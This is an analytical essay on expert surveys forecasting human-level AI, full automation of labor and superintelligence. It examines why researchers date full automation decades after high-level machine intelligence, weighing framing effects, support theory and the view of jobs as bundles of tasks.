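It is also unclear whether "vastly better" entails HLMI here. The 2016 paper describes the question as covering "all tasks", while Grace and colleagues describe it as covering "all professions". If it covers professions, the uncertainty over how HLMI relates to FAOL also applies to this pair.

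### A survey that asked for a date

In March 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence directly when they thought superintelligence would arrive. As Walsh reports, he used Bostrom's older definition and offered four answers. Of the 193 Fellows he contacted, 80 replied:

| Answer | Share | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
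| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

This question doesn't require human-level AI to come first. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and human-level AI in 2060 could answer it honestly. But the survey couldn't reveal that view, because it had no question about when human-level AI would arrive and because both dates fall under "more than 25 years".

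Comparing Etzioni's result with another survey doesn't help much. In early 2017, Walsh asked AI researchers when a machine would be able to do most professions as well as a typical human, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2061. That is consistent with Etzioni's result, but almost any date after 2041 would be too. Walsh warns that the question was ambiguous and the answers too coarse for firm conclusions. A useful test would need dates for both human-level AI and superintelligence from the same people, with definitions that settle which must come first.

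### A model with the order built in

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the path to superintelligence as a series of milestones. The first is an automated coder, which can do all the programming at a leading AI company. AI then takes over the rest of AI research, and progress speeds up until AI becomes superintelligent. The group simulates this process many times with different assumptions about how long each stage takes.

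A superintelligence would by definition excel at coding, so there are good grounds for putting the automated coder first. The order of the stages in between is more open to dispute. For example, AI might become better than any human scientist at judging which experiments to run while companies still needed human programmers. A forecaster who expects this would have to change the order of the stages in the model, because changing their speed can't represent it. The model assumes that superintelligence comes after the automated coder, so its forecast dates are no evidence for that order, and only the length of the delay is a result.

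### What a built-in order hides

The median dates for human-level AI and superintelligence don't give the median delay between them, so asking for the delay directly is a better way to learn how much time people will have to prepare. If the definitions require human-level AI to come first, this question rules out only answers that contradict them.

Suppose a researcher expects machines to become vastly better than people at all professions ten years before they beat people at the last few tasks. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists and estimate the probability of superintelligence within two years. She would presumably answer 100%, and so would a colleague who expects both milestones on the same day. AI Impacts couldn't tell the two views apart, and an analyst would probably read both answers as a belief in very rapid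 progress after HLMI.

Building an order into survey questions also hides contradictions in the answers. The reversal of HLMI and FAOL is visible only because AI Impacts asked for the two dates separately. If it had told respondents to assume FAOL and asked how long afterwards HLMI would arrive, no answer could have put HLMI first, and any confusion behind the answers would have stayed hidden.

Finally, a forecast of the delay between HLMI and superintelligence leaves the date of superintelligence surprisingly uncertain. Ines, the invented respondent, gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2073. Suppose she also gives superintelligence a 60% chance within 30 years of HLMI, and thinks this delay doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. In the half of her futures where HLMI arrives by 2043, superintelligence has at least 30 years to follow by 2073, so it does in 60% to 100% of them.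 This contributes 30 to 50 percentage points. In another 40% of her futures, HLMI arrives between 2043 and 2073. Superintelligence then has less than 30 years to follow, so it does in at most 60% of them, which adds up to 24 points. Her chance of superintelligence by 2073 could therefore be anything from 30% to 74%, whereas a direct question would have given a single number.

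## What researcher surveys show: all tasks, all occupations and single jobs

In every round of ESPAI, researchers put HLMI decades before FAOL. The table gives the year in which the average probability reached 50%, and the wait from the survey year to that date:

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | Wait for HLMI | Wait for FAOL | Ratio of waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
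| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 45 years | 122 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 38 years | 142 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 24 years | 93 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 18 years | 74 years | 4.1 |

The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the 2022 and 2023 dates come from Grace and colleagues. The dates for the last round come from Portfolio; AI Impacts' own report on that round is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For HLMI in the 2022 survey, Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060, which would raise that year's ratio from 3.7 to 3.8. The respondent counts are for whole rounds, so fewer people answered each of the two questions.

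According to Portfolio, AI Impacts is unsure why the gap is so large, but thinks the different definitions and wordings may partly explain it.

### A smaller gap, but the same ratio

Since 2022 the gap has shrunk from 104 years to 56, which looks as if researchers were becoming more consistent. The ratio of the waits gives no sign of that. It was 3.7 in 2022 and 4.1 in the latest round. (Respondents answered that one in December, so counting from 2025 is arguably fairer, and makes it 4.3.)

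The two measures differ because both waits got shorter by similar proportions. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for HLMI fell by 37% and the wait for FAOL by 35%. In the following round they fell by another 25% and 20%. If every respondent decided that AI progress would take half as long as they had thought, both waits would halve, and so would the gap between them, even though nobody had changed their mind about how the two milestones relate.

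With a ratio of four, the gap is three times the wait for HLMI. If researchers one day expect HLMI in five years and FAOL in twenty, the gap would be only 15 years, but the ratio would still be four.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for FAOL moved 26 years later. These opposite shifts would be strange if respondents saw the milestones as nearly the same event, but sampling error may explain part of the difference, because the FAOL date is much less precise.

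An error in the average probability shifts the FAOL date more than the HLMI date because the FAOL curve is flatter. In the 2023 survey, the average probability of HLMI rose from 10% by 2027 to 50% by 2047, or two percentage points a year. The average for FAOL rose from 10% by 2037 to 50% by 2116, or about half a point a year. An error of one point would move the HLMI date by roughly six months and the FAOL date by roughly two years. With 774 people answering the FAOL question, the standard error was at most 1.8 points, or about four years.

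The earlier rounds were smaller. If the same share of respondents was asked the FAOL question as in 2023, about 31%, then about 110 people answered it in 2016 and about 230 in 2022. On a curve with the 2023 slope, the standard error of the FAOL date could have been as large as ten years in 2016 and seven in 2022. The 26-year move between those two rounds would then be about twice the standard error of the difference, so it is only suggestive. The ratio's rise from 3.7 to 4.1 since 2022 is well within sampling error.

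Changes in who answered also make the trend across rounds less reliable than the gap between HLMI and FAOL within each round. AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical, but in 2023 it invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in the latest round. A more optimistic set of respondents would bring both dates forward, but would not by itself put HLMI before FAOL.

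### The 10% dates are closer together

AI Impacts also publishes the years in which the average probability reaches 10%. In the 2016 survey these were 2025 for HLMI and 2036 for FAOL, a gap of only 11 years. In the 2023 survey they were 2027 and 2037, a gap of only 10 years.

The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is fewer years at 10% probability than at even odds, but this is less reassuring because the ratio between the waits is similar. In 2023, the group asked about HLMI gave it, on average, a 10% chance within four years, while the group asked about FAOL gave it the same chance within 14. That is a ratio of 3.5, compared with 3.9 at even odds. In 2016, the ratio was 2.2 at 10% and 2.7 at even odds.

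The 10% dates also mostly reflect how soon the most optimistic researchers expect the milestones. If one respondent in ten is certain that FAOL will arrive within 14 years and the other nine give it no chance, the average is 10%. In 2016, for example, respondents on average gave FAOL a 10% chance within 20 years, but when AI Impacts asked people how long it would take for the chance to reach 10%, the median answer was 50 years.

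At least half of those who gave dates for FAOL in 2016 didn't expect its probability to reach 10% before 2066, but the average respondent to the HLMI question in the same round expected a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061.

### The gap in the raw answers

All the dates in the table above come from fitted curves, so one might suspect that the fitting produces the gap. It doesn't, because the gap is already there in the numbers that respondents typed. Adamczewski tabulated the raw medians for 2023:

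| Question put to respondents in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In how many years will the chance be 50%? | 20 years | 70 years |
| How likely is it within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |

These medians involve no gamma distribution and no averaging of probabilities. Each row comes from a different half of the sample, which saw a different wording of the question, and both halves put HLMI well ahead.

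Respondents who were asked for the probability of FAOL by 2043 gave a median of 2%. For HLMI by the same year, the median was 30%. A few extreme answers can't explain a gap that large between medians.

The raw waits are 20 and 70 years, a gap of 50 years and a ratio of 3.5. The fitted and averaged curves give 24 and 93 years, a gap of 69 years and a ratio of 3.9. Processing the answers may have widened the gap somewhat, but much of the increase probably comes from adding the fixed-years answers, which tend to be later.

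The raw answers from 2016 also place FAOL later than HLMI. Respondents' median estimates were 50 years for a 10% chance of FAOL, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The 100-year estimate is 22 years shorter than the 122 years on the published curve, but still more than twice the 45-year wait for HLMI.

### One job dated later than every task

A respondent can always explain a late date for FAOL by pointing to one job that is especially hard to automate. That explanation doesn't work for ESPAI's questions about named jobs. If an occupation counts as a task, machines can do each of these jobs once HLMI arrives, so none of them should have a later date than HLMI.

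In 2016, the forecasts for three of the four jobs passed this test, and the forecast for the respondents' own job, AI researcher, failed it. The respondents gave even odds of machines driving trucks by 2027, working in retail by 2031 and working as surgeons by 2053, all before the HLMI date of 2061.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* breaks the 2016 forecasts down by the region where respondents had been undergraduates. North Americans expected an even chance of HLMI in 74 years and Asians in 30. For the job of AI researcher, the figures were 123.6 years for North Americans and 109.0 for Asians. Both groups therefore expected machines to be able to do this one job later than they could do every task, by about 50 years for North Americans and 79 for Asians.

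This is a clearer ordering violation than the one between HLMI and FAOL, because it doesn't involve unknown future occupations or a long list of occupations, any of which might be an exception. The respondents also knew the job well, so they can hardly have misjudged what it contains. But someone who thinks research is more than its component tasks can still defend the respondents' order.

Chance could contribute to a gap of this kind. Suppose again that 31% of the 2016 respondents, about 110 people, answered the occupation questions, and that a third of them belonged to the Asian group. That leaves 37 people for the AI researcher question and about 80 for HLMI, so the standard error of the difference between their average probabilities could be as large as ten percentage points.

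The size of the difference has to be estimated from a similar curve. The 2023 forecast for FAOL took a comparable time to reach 50%, 93 years, and was at about 20% after 28 years. If the Asian respondents' forecast for AI researchers followed a similar curve, it was near 20% after 30 years, when their forecast for HLMI had reached 50%. That 30-point difference is about three times the largest plausible error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the North American answers differ in the same direction. These group sizes are guesses, though, and the estimate could be off by a good deal.

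### One job dated later than all jobs

Asian respondents also placed AI researcher later than full automation of labor (FAOL), forecasting 109.0 years for the single job and 104.2 years for all jobs.

This reversal is much smaller, at less than five years, but no interpretation of "task" can explain it, because AI research is itself an occupation. The same respondents also estimated dates for both milestones within one block of questions.

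Sampling error alone can't explain this result. When the same people answer both questions and each person's answers are in the logical order, the averages are too, however small the sample. So at least one of three things must have happened: some respondents reversed the order, some fitted curves crossed even though the underlying answers were in order, or the two averages covered slightly different people.

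The last possibility is plausible, because AI Impacts found in the 2023 round that respondents skipped the AI researcher question more than any other ordinary question. About 90% of those who saw it answered, compared with 96% for the average question. If people in 2016 behaved the same way, three or four of 37 respondents might have given a date for all jobs but not for their own. If they expected earlier dates than the rest, FAOL would look earlier than it should.

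Because the sample is small, one respondent's mistake could have caused the whole reversal. On a curve that rises by half a percentage point a year, 4.8 years correspond to a difference of about 2.4 points. One person in a group of 37 can shift the average by up to 2.7 points. That would be enough if the person was nearly certain of FAOL by some date but gave AI researchers almost no chance of being replaceable by then.

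Of the two violations involving AI researchers, the one with HLMI is too large to come from a few people's answers, but it disappears if an occupation is more than its tasks. The one with FAOL breaks the ordering constraint on any reading, but it might come from one person's answers.

### A mathematics problem dated after HLMI

Single tasks should also come no later than HLMI. Among ESPAI's 39 tasks in 2023, almost all did, by a wide margin. VentureBeat lists the four that researchers expected to take more than ten years to reach even odds:

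| Task | Wait for even odds | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 years | 2035 |
| Installing the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 years | 2040 |
| Proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 years | 2045 |
| Solving a long-unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 years | 2050 |

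Researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines beat people at every task, in 2047. They expected AI to take three more years to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because solving such a problem is one of the tasks HLMI would cover.

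But reaching HLMI may not require success at the mathematics task. HLMI compares machines with human workers, whereas the mathematics task sets a fixed target, and some of these problems may be beyond human mathematicians. If so, machines could be better than people at everything people do without solving any of them, and 2050 would be a coherent date.

The third row of the table gives this reply some support. Proving publishable theorems is part of mathematicians' work, so it belongs among the tasks that HLMI covers, and it is dated 2045, before HLMI. The only task dated after HLMI is the one that people may not be able to do. The reply is still open to question, because mathematicians do sometimes solve problems that others have failed to solve for a century, as Grigori Perelman did in 2002 and 2003 when he proved the Poincaré conjecture, one of the seven.

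A three-year difference is also weak evidence. Each respondent forecast four of the 39 tasks, so about 285 people forecast this one. At the HLMI curve's rate of two percentage points a year, three years correspond to at most six points, less than twice the largest possible standard error of the difference. With 39 tasks to compare, one small reversal like this could easily occur by chance.

AI may already have done the task that researchers put last. Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results a proof about the equations of fluid flow, which are the subject of another Millennium Prize problem. If mathematicians accept the proof as a full solution, AI will have done the task more than twenty years earlier than forecast. That error in the date would have no bearing on whether the forecasts were coherent when people made them.

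### Reversals between different surveys

Other surveys have used less demanding definitions of human-level AI, so their dates should be earlier than ESPAI's. In Walsh's 2017 survey, machines only had to match a typical person in most professions. The median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061, and the median roboticist by 2065.

ESPAI's HLMI requires far more than Walsh's milestone, yet the 2016 respondents gave it an earlier or equal date. One summary of their answers reaches 50% in 2057, four years before Walsh's date for AI researchers and eight years before the date for roboticists. AI Impacts' own average reaches 50% in 2061, which removes the reversal for AI researchers and shrinks it to four years for roboticists. A violation that depends on the choice of summary is weak evidence, especially as Walsh reported medians and AI Impacts averaged probabilities.

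*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of machine learning researchers from late 2019. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The machines don't have to be cheaper than people. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

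That date is one year earlier than ESPAI's in 2016 and the same as ESPAI's in 2022, so the order is just about right. But the dates are oddly close. If "all" includes the very last task, the final tenth of tasks should take considerable time, and bringing the cost below human wages might take even longer. Either these researchers expected AI to master the last tasks almost immediately after the others, or the exact definition had little influence on the year they gave.

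Third, differences between the samples may have hidden a real delay. Zhang and colleagues also asked some participants in the 2016 ESPAI about high-level machine intelligence again in 2019. The group's combined forecast in 2016 had given a 50% chance of it by 2062, and in 2019 that date moved to 2076. The panel was so small that this 14-year shift was not statistically significant. A reversal of four to eight years between two unrelated samples deserves even less confidence.

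The regional figures from 2016 show how easily the make-up of a sample can produce such a reversal. Asian respondents expected HLMI 44 years earlier than North American respondents did. If one survey has ten percentage points more Asian respondents than another, and correspondingly fewer North Americans, its date will be roughly four years earlier even if people from each region give the same answers in both. ESPAI's 2016 sample came from authors at two machine learning conferences. Walsh's experts came from AI and robotics more broadly, so there is no reason to expect the two samples to have the same mix of regions, specialities, career stages and employers.

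The comparison between HLMI and FAOL doesn't have this weakness, because respondents were randomly assigned to the two groups, which are therefore unlikely to differ much in region or speciality.

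## The view that the reversal is a framing effect

Respondents were randomly assigned to forecast either HLMI or FAOL, so the gap between the two groups must come from what they read. One explanation is that most respondents had no date in mind for either milestone and came up with one when they reached the question. The wording and the earlier questions would then have influenced how early or late a date they gave. This would be a framing effect, which is a change in answers caused by wording or context when the question's meaning stays the same.

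AI Impacts designed the survey with the possibility of a framing effect in mind. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists the occupation question as another way to elicit forecasts of HLMI, and calls the two questions "logically similar". Grace and colleagues are more cautious about the 2023 results. They write that the gap would seem to be a framing effect "insofar as HLMI and FAOL refer to the same event", and that they don't know what accounts for it. Adamczewski thinks it is legitimate to treat HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question. He adds that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree.

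The essayist Scott Alexander goes further in *Through a Glass Darkly*, comparing the researchers with respondents to a 2010 poll, more of whom supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". He doubts that anyone was confused about whether the two words meant the same people. He thinks those without a clear opinion formed one on the spot, and the friendlier word swayed some of them. He writes that many of the researchers had invented a computer vision program or helped robot arms assemble cars, and might never have thought about human-level AI in the survey's terms.

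Alexander acknowledges that the difference between the 2016 waits of 45 and 122 years is "more than a push", which is a difficulty for his comparison. He responds that people at least know something about gay rights, whereas nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, so small changes in wording can have large effects. He still thinks the forecasts contain some information.

In the 2016 survey, 39% of respondents told AI Impacts that they had thought a lot or a great deal about when HLMI or something similar would be developed, and only 33% said they had thought about it little or very little. Respondents may exaggerate how much they have thought about a subject, and someone can think hard about intelligent machines without considering every occupation. Even so, only some of the sample fit the description of experts meeting the topic for the first time.

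### Signs of improvisation

Better evidence that respondents improvise comes from milestones AI had already reached. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading poker players, and Alexander's three judges agreed that this met the survey's poker milestone. AI Impacts kept the milestone in the 2022 survey so that the rounds would match, and respondents expected it in 2027. The judges also credited ChatGPT, released three months after that survey ended, with five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

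Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that suits how hard a task sounds. If they had a date in mind, that date should have stayed the same between 2016 and 2022 unless they learned something new. If they had only a number of years in mind, the date should have moved six years later. Across the 32 milestones, the dates moved later by a median of three years, halfway between the two predictions.

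On this view, respondents give FAOL a later date than HLMI because "full automation of labor" sounds harder. But they can't be relying on the sound of the phrase alone, because the forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and December 2024, while its definition hardly changed.

### Two ways to ask for the same curve

The cleanest evidence of a framing effect comes from the two wordings AI Impacts uses for every milestone. In 2023, respondents asked for the year when HLMI would reach a given probability gave it a 50% chance within 17 years, while those asked for its probability by fixed years gave it a 50% chance within 34. Both groups read the same definition of HLMI, so the meaning of "task" cannot explain the difference.

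Ines, the invented respondent, gave the median answers of the half of respondents who had to name years. If she had been asked for probabilities instead, she would have answered 24%, 50% and 82% for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The actual medians in the half asked for probabilities were 10%, 30% and 50%.

The effect also appears with concrete milestones. Adamczewski finds it for retail sales, a job that every respondent has seen people do. Among people asked how likely machines were to be able to do this job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

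*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found a smaller effect in the same direction in 2016. In a regression adjusting for region, gender, citations and seniority, respondents who had to name years gave waits for HLMI about 29% shorter than those who had to give probabilities (a coefficient of −0.34 on the logarithm of the wait, p = 0.044). The paper calls the two wordings logically equivalent and reports that the effect appeared in all its questions about timing and in the pilot studies.

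A respondent with a settled curve would have read different points off the same curve. The size of the effect suggests that many respondents had no such curve, or only a vague one.

### Examples that stand in for "all"

No one can think of every task or every occupation. A respondent who has just estimated dates for a few examples may judge the whole set by them, and ESPAI's example tasks were very different from its example occupations.

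Grace and colleagues list only six of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey as more than ten years from even odds. Two of these are missing from VentureBeat's list of four: replicating a high-quality machine learning paper (12 years) and researching and writing one (19 years). Of the four named jobs, respondents expected machines to drive trucks and sell goods fairly soon, but to do the work of surgeons and AI researchers later than any of the 39 tasks. Extrapolating from four typical tasks would give an earlier date than extrapolating from the four jobs.

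This explanation works for HLMI only if respondents saw the tasks first. In 2016 they didn't, because AI Impacts asked about HLMI near the start and about single tasks much later. The gap was already 77 years in that round, so easy tasks cannot have been its main cause. In 2023, respondents appear to have been asked about four tasks before HLMI. The questions about jobs came before the FAOL question in both rounds.

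The request to name one of the last jobs to become automatable probably influenced respondents more than the four jobs did, because it made them think of a specific job that could keep "all occupations" from becoming automatable. The HLMI group was not asked to name the hardest task.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain why such a prompt might matter. They propose that people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A, when B is the alternative, is

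P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each. The main assumption is that support tends to rise when someone breaks a general description into specific cases, because the cases bring forgotten possibilities to mind and make remembered ones more vivid.

In one of their experiments, people estimated causes of death in the United States. One group gave natural causes a probability of 58%. Other participants gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, which add up to 73%. Together, these three categories cover the same deaths as natural causes.

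FAOL fails to arrive by a given date if machines still can't do at least one occupation. The ESPAI questions divide this failure into cases, in which the occupation that machines can't do might be surgeon, AI researcher, or the one the respondent has just written down. They don't divide success into cases, because a machine that can drive trucks is only one of the many things FAOL requires. This increases the support for failure, so respondents judge FAOL less likely.

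Suppose Ines had been in the FAOL group and, without the lead-up, would have found the evidence for and against FAOL by 2047 equally strong. With a support of 1 on each side, she would say 50%. If thinking about surgeons, researchers and her hardest job raised the support against FAOL by 2047 to 4, she would say 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The difference between 50% and 20% is roughly the difference between the two published curves in 2047.

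But a fourfold increase in support is a large effect for five examples to produce. In the cause-of-death experiment, the odds of natural causes roughly doubled, from 58:42 to 73:27, if one treats the sum of the separate answers as the judgment of the whole. In the raw ESPAI answers, among people asked about the next 20 years, the mean probability was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL, which again requires nearly four times as much support for failure. The medians were 30% and 2%, which would require 21 times as much.

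Support theory also doesn't establish which date is better. FAOL depends on the last occupation to be automated, so a respondent who thinks about the hardest job is applying the definition correctly. The lead-up may have made the FAOL group too pessimistic, or the HLMI group may have overlooked the hardest tasks without it.

### A shift of six hundred thousand times

A survey about human extinction found a much larger effect of examples and response format. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, specialists in various risks and superforecasters estimated dangers to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

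In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute first showed participants ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Participants then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

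The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change mattered. Readers discussing the announcement suggested separating the two by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Grace and colleagues also think that expertise and quantitative training might partly protect AI researchers from the effect.

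The result supports the framing account because it shows that examples from one end of a range can pull answers towards that end, as the hardest job might in ESPAI. But the factor of 600,000 makes the comparison look stronger than it is, because near zero even a huge ratio can be a small difference. The graduates' median moved by only two percentage points, whereas the median chance within 20 years differs by 28 points between HLMI and FAOL. Someone who has no idea whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a million can easily be moved from one answer to the other, but moving someone from 30% to 2% takes a stronger effect.

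### Whether wording can produce a factor of four

The year wording in ESPAI changes forecasts by a factor of two, which is too little to explain why the wait for FAOL in 2023 was 3.9 times the wait for HLMI. It can't explain even part of the gap, because AI Impacts used both wordings for both milestones and weighted them equally.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts remains even when the comparison is chosen to favor agreement. If we use the HLMI forecasts from the half of the sample that gives late dates and the FAOL forecasts from the half that gives early ones, the raw medians reach a 50% chance of HLMI after 40 years and of FAOL after 70.

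Defenders of the framing account can reply that several influences may have combined. If the hard sample jobs doubled the wait, and the request for one of the last jobs doubled it again, the wait would be four times as long. They can also point out that the year wording is a modest change, since it leaves the definition and the earlier questions the same. HLMI and FAOL differ in their names, their definitions and the questions that come before them, so a larger effect would be natural. A factor of four is therefore possible, but nobody has measured either doubling.

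The dates for single items are harder to explain this way. Researchers gave even odds of AI writing a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years, but expected automating the job of AI researcher to take longer than any of the tasks, the most distant of which was 27 years away. They gave these dates before being asked to name one of the last jobs to be automated, and neither question contained the word "all". A good part of the gap between tasks and occupations therefore appeared before the prompts that support theory relies on.

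Respondents may have been more cautious about the occupation because writing a paper is only part of a researcher's job. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the word "occupation" itself makes people cautious, as a defender of the framing view still could. If the simpler explanation is right, respondents noticed a real difference between the questions, and framing alone does not explain the effect.

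### A test in the existing data

The 2023 data can be used to check whether examples influence the dates people give for HLMI. Each respondent dated four randomly assigned tasks. If respondents treat these tasks as a sample of "every task", those assigned harder ones should give later dates for HLMI.

An analyst would have to rank the tasks by the whole sample's forecasts, not by each person's answers. A respondent who expects slow progress will give late dates for both the tasks and HLMI, so the two sets of dates would be correlated even if the tasks didn't influence the HLMI date. The random draw avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what respondents believe.

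If every combination of four tasks was equally likely, about half of the respondents received at least one of the six tasks that researchers placed more than ten years away. The 1,714 people in the HLMI forecast would then split into two groups of roughly 857. The standard error of the difference between the groups' mean probabilities would be at most 2.4 percentage points, or a little over a year on the HLMI curve. A shift of two or three years would be detectable, and anchoring would have to produce a far larger shift to account for much of a 69-year gap.

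No one seems to have published this comparison, although Adamczewski has released his code and the survey data. The 2016 round could serve as a control. Respondents in that round were asked about HLMI before the tasks, so the tasks they received should make no difference to their HLMI forecasts.

The same method doesn't work for FAOL, because everyone in that group saw the same four jobs. Respondents wrote in different final jobs, but they chose these themselves, so a person who picked a very hard job may already have been expecting slow progress. To measure how the questions about individual jobs affect the FAOL date, AI Impacts would have to skip them for a random half of the group.

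## The view that the two questions describe different events

Wording can produce a framing effect only if both questions mean the same thing. If respondents took HLMI and FAOL to be different events, they could date them decades apart without contradicting themselves.

AI Impacts considered this possibility in the preprint on the 2023 round, where Grace and colleagues mention two misreadings they thought possible after testing the questions. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or they may have dated the adoption of AI instead of its feasibility. Neither suggestion appears in the journal version, where Grace and colleagues say only that participants may see the two milestones as "less closely connected". In both versions, they mention that only the HLMI question assumed that science would continue without disruption.

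If respondents did read the questions in one of these ways, their other answers should show it.

### Physical work

"High-level machine intelligence" sounds like something that happens inside a computer. A researcher who works on language models might read "every task" as every task that takes thought, and consider physical work only when a question mentions surgeons and truck drivers. On that reading, HLMI would require only software, while FAOL would also require robots.

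One of the survey's 39 tasks is a good check on this. To install the electrical wiring in a new home, a robot has to drill, climb and thread cable through a building it has never seen. In 2023, respondents gave this even odds by 2040, seven years before HLMI. They put the job of surgeon after 2050. Wiring and surgery both take skilled hands, so physical work alone can't explain why one comes at least ten years after the other. (Cost may explain some of it. A task counts as feasible once a well-funded lab could do it, whatever the price, but a machine surgeon has to be cheaper than a human one.)

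Three of the other tasks are physical too: folding laundry, assembling Lego from instructions, and beating human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. Respondents expected all three within ten years.

The jobs that respondents listed as among the last to become automatable fit this explanation even less well. If robots were the obstacle, people should have written in plumbers, roofers and care workers. Instead, computing and science led the list, followed by healthcare, management (49 answers) and arts, media and sport (39). Of these five, only healthcare consists largely of physical work, though some scientists also work with their hands. The building, repair and factory trades each got fewer answers than any of the five, although their combined total could still be a fair number.

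Even someone who accepts this reading has to explain the size of the gap. Read this way, the 2023 forecasts imply that machines would outthink every engineer by 2047, but that robots designed with those machines' help would take another 69 years to match humans at manual work.

The survey data would allow a direct test. If every combination of four tasks was equally likely, about 36% of respondents dated at least one of the four physical tasks, apparently before they reached the HLMI question. These respondents had just been reminded that "task" covers physical work. If the others had forgotten this, the reminded group should give clearly later dates for HLMI.

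### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Labour economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, describes occupations this way. Machines can take over many of a job's tasks without taking over the job.

Suppose a scientist spends nine tenths of her week on work that machines learn to do instantly, and the last tenth choosing what to study and deciding whether to believe the results. She can now get at most ten times as much done, because the last tenth takes as long as before and has become a bottleneck. Her employer still needs her for that work, even though machines do 90% of what she used to do.

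Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, raise the same concern about research in general: faster work on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks hold it up. They analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists came back to clarify, check or revise the output. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request took more expertise. (All three researchers work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A follow-up message also doesn't prove that the scientist was needed, since some people check work that is already right.)

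Small failure rates matter more in a bundle of tasks than in a single task. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from O\*NET. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, at a quality that is just good enough.

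If a project needs twenty of these tasks in a row, and nobody corrects the mistakes, a machine that succeeds at each task 97% of the time completes all twenty in 54% of attempts. At 88%, it completes them in only 8%. This assumes that failures are independent and that the machine can't notice and repair them, so the real figures could be much better. But lists of separate tasks tend to leave out the work of noticing and repairing mistakes.

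This has partly happened in AI research itself. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes from public evidence that the leading companies are close to handing over the execution of their research to AI, including writing most of the code, filtering training data and supplying the reward signal during training. It reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026, and that AI agents in OpenAI's research organization did the equivalent of 5.7 days of work for each day a person there worked.

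The rest is harder to list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that researchers must manage ambiguous goals, and that finding out whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model takes a long time. The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected the same sequence, in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then handles parts of a project while people keep control of the overall direction, and only later runs whole research cycles alone.

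This explanation also fits the order of ESPAI's four named jobs, which physical work does not. The middle columns below are rough judgments, and the dates come from the 2023 round:

| Job | Physical work | Open-ended responsibility | Even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck driver | Much | Little | By the mid-2030s or so |
| Retail salesperson | Some | Little | By the mid-2030s or so |
| Surgeon | Much | Much | After 2050 |
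| AI researcher | Little | Much | After 2050 |

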